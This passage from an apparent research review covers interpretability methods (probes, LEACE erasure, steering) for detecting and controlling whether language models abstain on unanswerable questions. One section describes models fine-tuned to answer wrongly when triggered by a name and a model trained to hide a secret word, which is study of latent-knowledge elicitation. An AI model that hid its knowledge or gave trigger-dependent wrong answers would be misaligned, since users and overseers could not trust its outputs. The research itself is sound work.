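Genre could explain this without any link between answerability and willingness to answer. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include matters of taste and philosophy, which a chat model will discuss at length, and sums with missing quantities, which look more like quiz questions. Suppose half of the unanswerable questions invite discussion, score −2.2 and lead to abstention 10% of the time, while the other half resemble quiz questions, score −1.2 and lead to abstention 40% of the time. The average score is then −1.40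 for abstentions and −1.80 for answers, close to the observed values, even though the score is unrelated to abstention within either half.

The answerable questions fit this account too, since those the model abstained on also score higher than those it answered. Comparing questions within each of SelfAware's categories would test this account. The experiment also had no text-only baseline. Word counts alone predict SelfAware's labels well, so much of the 97.4% could come from wording.

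### Impossible questions and the direction for refusal

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and earlier research traced this refusal to a single direction. A model that detects an impossible question might use the same mechanism to decline it. Du and Hu tested whether the direction they found using impossible mathematics and Python questions matches the refusal direction. The models often answer such questions as if they were answerable. One gave 0 as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, and one gave `True` for `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error.

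They calculated the refusal direction as a difference of means between 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Across 11 models and both sets of questions, its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130. This is more than random directions would give, but the two directions are close to perpendicular.

The cosine between the impossibility and refusal directions is low partly because Du and Hu removed the main variation among answerable prompts from the impossibility direction. Without this step, the cosine averages 0.24 and reaches 0.78 on one model. They attribute about four fifths of the larger value to shared topic and format. Despite the low cosine, the refusal direction alone separates impossible from answerable mathematics questions with an average AUROC of 0.83. Scores along one direction can therefore respond strongly to a property even when that property's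 direction, measured this way, is nearly perpendicular to the first.

Du and Hu also built a behaviour direction by comparing impossible questions where the model acknowledged the problem, for example by calling a value undefined, with those it answered anyway. Across three models, this direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction. Each comparison used only about 50 questions, so the individual values are imprecise. For Python questions on Mistral 7B, for instance, the 95% interval for the cosine with the impossibility direction runs from −0.04 to 0.32.

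None of the replies in these comparisons contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". A study that detects abstention by such phrases would therefore count them all as answers, including those that correctly call the value undefined.

To test whether the impossibility direction affects behaviour, Du and Hu added it to the last token's state, or subtracted it, throughout generation. They counted how often an originally normal answer became a claim that the question was invalid, or the reverse, and deducted the changes caused by a random direction of the same length. The effects on Mistral 7B, in percentage points, were:

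| Questions | Direction added to answerable questions | Direction subtracted from impossible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33 | 38 |
| Python | 35 | 44 |

On Python questions, adding the direction had an effect of 2 points at the two lowest strengths, 12.5 points at the third and 35 points at the fourth. In three other models, the effect was 22 to 52 points on Python questions but less consistent on mathematics. Strong interventions often turned these models' output into nonsense. At the second-highest strength, 32% to 46% of their replies were nonsense, compared with 10% of Mistral's. Language models helped label the replies, and an author reviewed only uncertain cases.

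The intervention worked less well on the SQuAD pairs. Adding the direction changed 4% to 24% of replies beyond the control. Du and Hu could not measure the effect of subtracting it, because the four models together had acknowledged a missing answer only seven times. Explicit refusals hardly increased on any of the three datasets, so the direction does not simply add refusal phrases.

Du and Hu interpret the results as a routing failure, in which the model has an internal signal that a question is impossible but does not pass it to the mechanism for refusal. Refusal training did not create this signal, since probes detect impossible mathematics questions with an average AUROC of 0.98 in six base models, which have not had that training.

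It is less certain that the signal tracks impossibility itself, because the probe did best on problems where one or two symbols are enough to show that the problem is impossible. Adding a direction that encoded only those symbols might also make the model call a valid expression undefined.

### Using the probe to challenge false premises

A model may also fail to use a signal because its instructions give it no way to do so. Wagner told models to look for false premises in CREPE questions, first by asking them directly whether each question rested on one. The probability of their answer had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for probes on the hidden states.

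He then gave two models 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, none of which he had used to train the probes. An extra instruction told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Wagner gave this instruction for all questions, for a random 35%, or for the 35% that the probe scored as most suspect. Each cell shows the percentage of false-premise questions that the model challenged, followed by the percentage of sound questions:

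| Questions with the extra instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All | 74, 57 | 76, 78 |
| Random 35% | 26, 20 | 27, 27 |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42, 14 | 41, 16 |

When every question carried the instruction, the models challenged sound questions almost as often as faulty ones, or more often. For example, Llama objected to one question by falsely claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. With the probe, the models challenged questions more selectively but left more than half of the false premises unchallenged.

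By the usual definition, the probe raises the precision of Llama's challenges on this balanced sample from 56% to 75%, although Wagner says it roughly triples the precision of the challenges. Only a quarter of the questions in CREPE's test data have a false presupposition, so at the same rates half of the challenges there would still be to sound questions.

The challenges also have to be correct. When the instruction was added to every question, Llama's challenge matched CREPE's reference correction for 47% of the false premises and Qwen's for 61%, as judged by an automatic comparison. Some of the other challenges were confident but wrong, and some were probably valid but worded differently from the reference.

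The random choice shows that the improvement does not come from giving the instruction less often, but not that hidden states are necessary. A gate based on word counts or on the models' own yes/no answers would have been a stronger comparison, particularly for Llama, whose own answers reached an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.73 for its logistic probe.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model so that its output contradicts what it has learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. The resulting models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 41 + 25 it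 accepts 76 and rejects 66.

In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe trained on them could follow either. Bob's prompts separate the two, because on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe has an AUROC of 1 if it follows the truth and 0 if it follows the output. Probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly continued to follow the truth on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and one trained on the truth.

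A harder test trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and scored them on Bob's hardest. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 for Bob's labels and a ceiling of 0.87 for the truth. The share of the gap that it recovered is

$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

or 75% before rounding.

Probes on the middle layers followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose probe reaches at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. This is another reason to be cautious about answerability probes on the last layer, such as those of Slobodkin and colleagues.

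The trained mistakes are simple, and a model can make them by computing the right answer and changing it at the end. In an ordinary mistake, the model may never have computed the right answer, so a probe would have nothing to recover. Later work studies other kinds of hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and recovered the word by questioning the model and by analysing its internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combines sparse autoencoders with interventions and reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive. That figure has to be weighed against how often the method reports hidden knowledge in a model that has none.

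The same design would work for answerability. A researcher could fine-tune a model to answer the answerable questions and reply "unanswerable" to the rest when the prompt names Alice, and to do the reverse when it names Bob. Training a probe on Alice's prompts and testing it on Bob's would then show whether its score tracks the question's answerability or the reply the model is about to give.

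## Removing or adding the probe's direction inside the model

A probe can read answerability accurately from hidden states even if the model doesn't use that information. Chat models answer many unanswerable questions that probes easily identify, so the information often doesn't affect the reply. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs and compare the new reply with the original.

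*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between removing information, which tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and inserting it, which tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Neither test shows what the information is about. If a direction encoded only that the reply will begin with "unanswerable", removing it would make the model abstain less, and adding it would make the model abstain more. The same would happen if the direction encoded answerability and the model used it to decide whether to abstain.

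### How LEACE erases a property

After a successful linear erasure, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the state. Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when both classes have the same average state. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average state, so if the average states are equal, the probe's average scores are too. Under any convex loss, including logistic loss, a probe then does best with all its weights at zero.

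Many edits would make the averages equal, including setting every state to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the linear edit that moves the states the least, measured by the average squared distance. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the average of all states, $\mu$.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that the states vary equally in every direction.
3. Keep only the part along the direction that separates the class averages in the whitened space.
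4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract what remains from the original state.

With two classes, these steps combine into

$$r(h) = h - \frac{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v$$

where $v$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all states. Every state moves along $v$. The distance it moves depends on its score along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which is the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds.

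For the four training questions used earlier to build a probe, $v$ is (3, 1), $\mu$ is (2.5, 1.5) and $\Sigma^{-1}v$ is proportional to (5, −2):

| Question | State | State after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | (3, 1) | (2.19, 0.73) |
| Unanswerable | (5, 3) | (2.81, 2.27) |
| Answerable | (1, 2) | (2.96, 2.65) |
| Answerable | (1, 0) | (2.04, 0.35) |

Both classes now average (2.5, 1.5). The average squared distance moved is 2.88, compared with 3.35 for a perpendicular projection that also equalises the averages.

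The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in both classes and still be informative by AUROC. For example, if one class has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and the other has three scores of 0, both average 0, but the AUROC is 0.33 rather than the 0.5 of an uninformative score. A language model's later layers may also recover information that no linear probe can find, because they are nonlinear.

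### Erasing answerability from Flan-UL2

Slobodkin and colleagues applied LEACE to answerability in 2023, in one model and on one dataset. They fitted it to the last-layer states of Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0 training questions, using prompts without a hint that a question might be unanswerable. On the test questions they applied the edit only in the first generation step. Slobodkin and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

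| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for recognising unanswerable questions | 50.1 | 31.2 |
| The same, if any candidate reply admits it | 65.4 | 32.7 |
| Exact match with the reference, answerable questions | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Word overlap with the reference, answerable questions | 94.1 | 91.8 |

The model generates several candidate replies and normally returns the most probable one. The second row also counts the rejected candidates. Before erasure, these often included an admission that the question has no answer. After erasure, counting them adds only 1.5 points.

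The drop in F1 is easier to interpret as a share of questions. Exact match over all questions fell from 60.2 to 50.2. Given the number of questions in each class, this implies that Flan-UL2 recognised about 33% of the unanswerable questions before the erasure and 18.5% after it. The figures also imply that the model abstained on very few answerable questions, so its score on those questions fell mostly because its answers got worse.

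Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the erased subspace influences the model's behaviour on answerability. The drop in performance on answerable questions makes it less clear what the subspace contains. The edit may have removed other information that the model needs to phrase an answer. Alternatively, the model may use its estimate of whether the passage contains an answer when it extracts one. Or almost any edit at this point may lower performance by a few percent.

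The choice of layer is also a problem, because the last layer is so close to the output. Flan-UL2 already abstained on a third of the unanswerable test questions, so the average state for unanswerable training questions probably reflects, in part, that the model is about to write "unanswerable". Erasing the difference between the class averages would then make that answer less likely even if no earlier layer had used answerability to produce it.

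### Random directions and restored labels

Slobodkin and colleagues do not report a control erasure. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had already introduced two controls for such experiments in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps until no new classifier does better than guessing.

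Their main control removes the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
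| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe's accuracy can't establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. In the last row, a probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, but removing that information does not hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (0.085). The control matters in the first row, where removing grammatical relations nearly destroys word prediction, but so does removing 738 random directions from the model's 768-dimensional states.

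The other control gives the correct label back to the model and fine-tunes the output layer. If performance recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, performance recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed something else. This control overstates recovery, because fine-tuning with the labels improved BERT by 3 to 4 points even without an erasure.

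The layer where a property seems to matter most also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also found LEACE more targeted than INLP, which makes random changes to the states as it removes the target property.

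A fair control for Flan-UL2 would have to be stricter than removing a random direction. LEACE removes a single direction for a two-class label, and a random direction among thousands usually carries almost no information. In Belrose and colleagues' tests on Meta's LLaMA models, erasing random subspaces at every layer left the prediction loss unchanged to two decimal places. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) instead draws random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the states, so they tend to lie where the states vary a lot. Fitting LEACE to shuffled answerability labels would have roughly the same effect, because the difference between the means of two random groups of states follows that covariance.

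The most informative control would erase another real property of the questions, such as whether the answer is a person or a date. If this also lowered exact match by about 5 points but left abstention unchanged, the drop on answerable questions would look like a general effect of editing, and the loss of abstention would look specific to erasing answerability. If abstention fell just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about answerability. Restoring the label would be less useful, since a fine-tuned model could copy the label "unanswerable" into its reply.

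### Erasure when features are correlated

Removing a probe's direction can also damage the wrong feature, because the probe may give weight to a nuisance feature it doesn't need. Kumar and colleagues proved that projecting out such a probe's direction mixes the target feature with the others, and that later projections can't undo this. Enough rounds of projection may destroy all the information in the state.

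The earlier example of a maximum-margin probe shows this in two dimensions. The first entry of each state is the target, and the second is 1 for an opinion question and −1 for a factual one. The probe's direction is (1, 1):

| Question | State | After projecting out (1, 1) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, opinion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Unanswerable, factual | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
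| Answerable, factual | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Answerable, opinion | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

The projection leaves the target readable in two of the four states and erases the second entry in the other two. A model that relied only on whether a question asks for an opinion would now fail on half the questions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had been using answerability. A second round of projection would remove (1, −1) and leave nothing.

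Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on synthetic data and on three kinds of text classification. The stronger the correlation between the task and the property to be removed, the more task information the projections destroyed, until the classifier could only guess. Even when a classifier had not used the property, the projections made it less accurate or made it start using the property.

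LEACE does better in the table. It keeps the second entry exactly and removes the target completely. But target and nuisance are uncorrelated there. Suppose that they agree in 90% of questions, as in the earlier model of a mixed score, and that there is no noise. LEACE then gives:

| Question | Share | State | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, factual | 45% | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Answerable, opinion | 5% | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.4) |
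| Unanswerable, factual | 5% | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.4) |
| Unanswerable, opinion | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.6) |

Both answerability classes average (0.5, 0.5), as LEACE guarantees. But within each question type, factual or opinion, the second entry still perfectly separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The gap between the two large groups in that entry has also shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so with some noise, a model that used only the opinion feature would make many more mistakes after an erasure meant for answerability. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes the overall guarantee from a stricter one that must hold within each question type.

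Belrose and colleagues' results on biographies are consistent with this. They erased gender from BERT's states and tested a classifier of professions. Before the erasure, the rate at which the classifier recognised a person's profession differed between men and women by 0.198 (root mean square across professions). Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased states raised it to 0.158, because much of the gender bias was still available through other features.

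### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on answerability should change answerability fully and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2024) scores the first demand as completeness, which measures how fully the intervention changes the target, and the second as selectivity, which measures how little it changes another property. The paper treats the two as a trade-off and combines them by the harmonic mean, as F1 combines precision and recall. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its combined score is zero.

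Separate probes measure both quantities. In the version used by *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), selectivity for a property with two values is

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{d(p_{\text{after}},\,p_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where $p$ is the probe's pair of probabilities, $d$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in them, and $m$ is the largest change possible from the starting point. Suppose a probe for "asks for an opinion" gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before an erasure of answerability and 0.5 and 0.5 after it. Then $d$ is 0.2, $m$ is 0.7 and selectivity is 0.71. With a completeness of 1, the combined score would be 0.83.

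*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains why this trade-off undermines conclusions about use. A more powerful intervention may remove more of the target but also do more unintended damage, and the researcher can't tell which changed the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B with LEACE and with an older method, SAL. Both methods can equalise the class averages, but the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

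The scores depend on the probes used to measure them. If a probe for answerability reads genre instead, removing genre would look like complete erasure even if answerability could still be decoded. Canby and colleagues' method therefore needs probes that have already passed tests such as matched pairs. Slobodkin and colleagues measured neither score, although LEACE guarantees completeness for linear probes on the data it was fitted to.

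### Steering a model to abstain

Lavi and colleagues tested their direction by adding it to the model's state. They kept the layer, position and abstention instruction that they had used to select it:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the normalised direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, from −2 to 2. Lavi and colleagues report these abstention rates, averaged over the datasets:

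| Strength | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

They conclude that the direction causally influences the decision to abstain, and the figures support this. They also say the experiment validates the unanswerability signal in the direction, which is a stronger claim. They had chosen the direction for its effect on the reply "unanswerable", and they tested it on examples from the validation set, which they had also used to choose it. This selection nearly guaranteed a strong effect on abstention.

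The figures are consistent with the direction encoding either answerability or an inclination to abstain. In the first case, adding it makes the model treat the passage as insufficient and abstain as instructed. In the second, the model abstains without any change in how it represents the passage. Both explanations predict abstention on nearly every question at +2. At −2, the models still abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, by 17.4 points, so either some information about answerability affected the reply through something other than this direction, or the subtraction was too weak to remove that information.

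The direction's success as a classifier is evidence for the first reading. It identified more unanswerable questions than the model's own replies did under the same instruction, so it can't reflect only the final decision. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes give similar evidence. On SQuAD, a hint in the prompt raised the F1 of Flan-UL2's replies from 46.3 to 92.3, but a probe trained without the hint (90.4) did as well as one trained with it (89.9). The probes' accuracy did not depend on whether the model actually abstained.

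An inclination to abstain could still explain both results, because it can vary without changing the reply. Suppose the probability that a model begins its reply with "unanswerable" is 0.27 on a typical unanswerable question and 0.007 on a typical answerable one. The model will usually answer both, but a probe that read this probability would separate the two kinds of question well, and a researcher could set the probe's threshold far below the level at which the model abstains.

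### Tests that would separate answerability from abstention

One test would vary the correct reply to unanswerable questions. The first prompt tells the model to write "A" if the passage contains the answer and "B" if it doesn't, and the second swaps the letters. Adding a direction for unanswerability should make "B" more likely in the first prompt and "A" more likely in the second. There is no reason to expect this from a direction for abstaining, and a direction for the word "unanswerable" would make that word more likely in both prompts.

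Researchers could also keep the passage and question fixed and change only the pressure to answer, for example by offering "unanswerable" as a reply in one prompt and demanding a best guess in another. The question's answerability is the same in both, so a probe that measures it should give both prompts the same score. The test requires using the same frozen probe for both prompts. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each, and the two may have had different directions.

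A gentler intervention would avoid pushing states far outside their normal range. For a matched pair with states $h_U$ and $h_A$, a researcher can give the answerable question the score of its unanswerable partner:

$$\tilde h_A = h_A + \big[(h_U-h_A)\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

This changes the score by the natural difference between the two questions' scores and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Combined with the swapped letters, it would test whether a normal-sized difference along the direction changes the model's judgement of the passage. Any of these experiments would also need a comparison with other directions, as in Du and Hu's steering with impossible questions, and Lavi and colleagues report none.

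### The best probe and the best steering direction

Using one direction both to classify and to steer assumes that the same direction suits both purposes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a continuous range of directions between linear discriminant analysis and the difference of means $v$:

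$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}v$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for how the states scatter, and a very large one gives back $v$. A stronger push has larger side effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured by how much the push changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

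For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a $\lambda$ of about one to three times the average variance within the classes. Their AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions had a $\lambda$ of 10 to 316 times that variance, which put them much closer to the difference of means. The best $\lambda$ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction with a $\lambda$ near the best value for probing had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

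The likely reason is that probing and steering work best with different directions. A probe works better when it cancels variation unrelated to the label, so its weights can point well away from the line between the class averages. Steering has to move a state along that line. In the example of four questions, discriminant analysis gives (5, −2) and the difference of means is (3, 1), with a cosine of 0.76 between them. In the language models, directions near the probing optimum had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. LEACE reads with the discriminant direction and moves states along the difference of means.

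For sentiment, how much worse a good probe steered depended more on the set-up. In the main experiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. When the probe and the intervention used the same texts, directions at one times the average variance had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. In both versions, the optimum for probing differed from the optimum for steering.

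A good answerability probe may thus fail to steer the model, so that failure would not show that the probe reads the wrong property. A direction can also steer well without being an accurate probe. Lavi and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their logistic classifier was slightly more accurate within a dataset than the direction they chose for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker's measurements also suggest that the strengths Lavi and colleagues report are probably not in the unit their formula implies, but in another, perhaps multiples of the original difference of means. Gemma's states were about 40,000 units long at layer 21. Adding a vector of length 2, as the formula implies, would change such a state by one part in 20,000, yet Lavi and colleagues obtained large effects on the same model a few layers later.

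### Which answers give way to abstention

Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards abstention on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, with "I don't know" as a permitted reply. Each model answered every question once normally and five more times with random sampling. The steering direction was the difference of means between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The models abstained anyway on 68% to 92% of the questions in the first group, so Sadeghi and Becker say the direction mainly separates upcoming abstentions from correct answers.

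They called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it and confident if at least four did. The table shows the increase in abstention in percentage points:

| Original answer | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and uncertain | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong and uncertain, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong and confident | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

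Adding the direction had a much larger effect on answers that the model gave inconsistently. At higher strengths, random directions also affected these answers more, so part of this difference reflects how easily any disturbance changes an uncertain answer. Adding the direction increased abstention even though all these questions have answers, so an increase in abstention is not evidence that a direction represents answerability.

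Steering also hardly helped the models find the right answer. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly even though one of its sampled answers was correct, 3% to 11% were answered correctly after steering along the probe's direction, compared with 6% to 9% after steering along a random direction. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions.

Here the best probe was a fairly good steering direction, with 73% to 100% of the effect of the difference of means on uncertain errors. Sadeghi and Becker also used the probe as a gate, steering only the questions it flagged. For the same loss of correct answers, steering with the gate increased abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points on LLaMA, 25 on Qwen and 17 on Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 without it. By their preset criterion, a gate based on the entropy of the first answer token did better than the probe on LLaMA, keeping 90%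 of the full gain with 46% of the loss in correct answers, but it failed on Qwen, where the probe passed. Both gates failed on Gemma, though the full loss there was only four or five correct answers.
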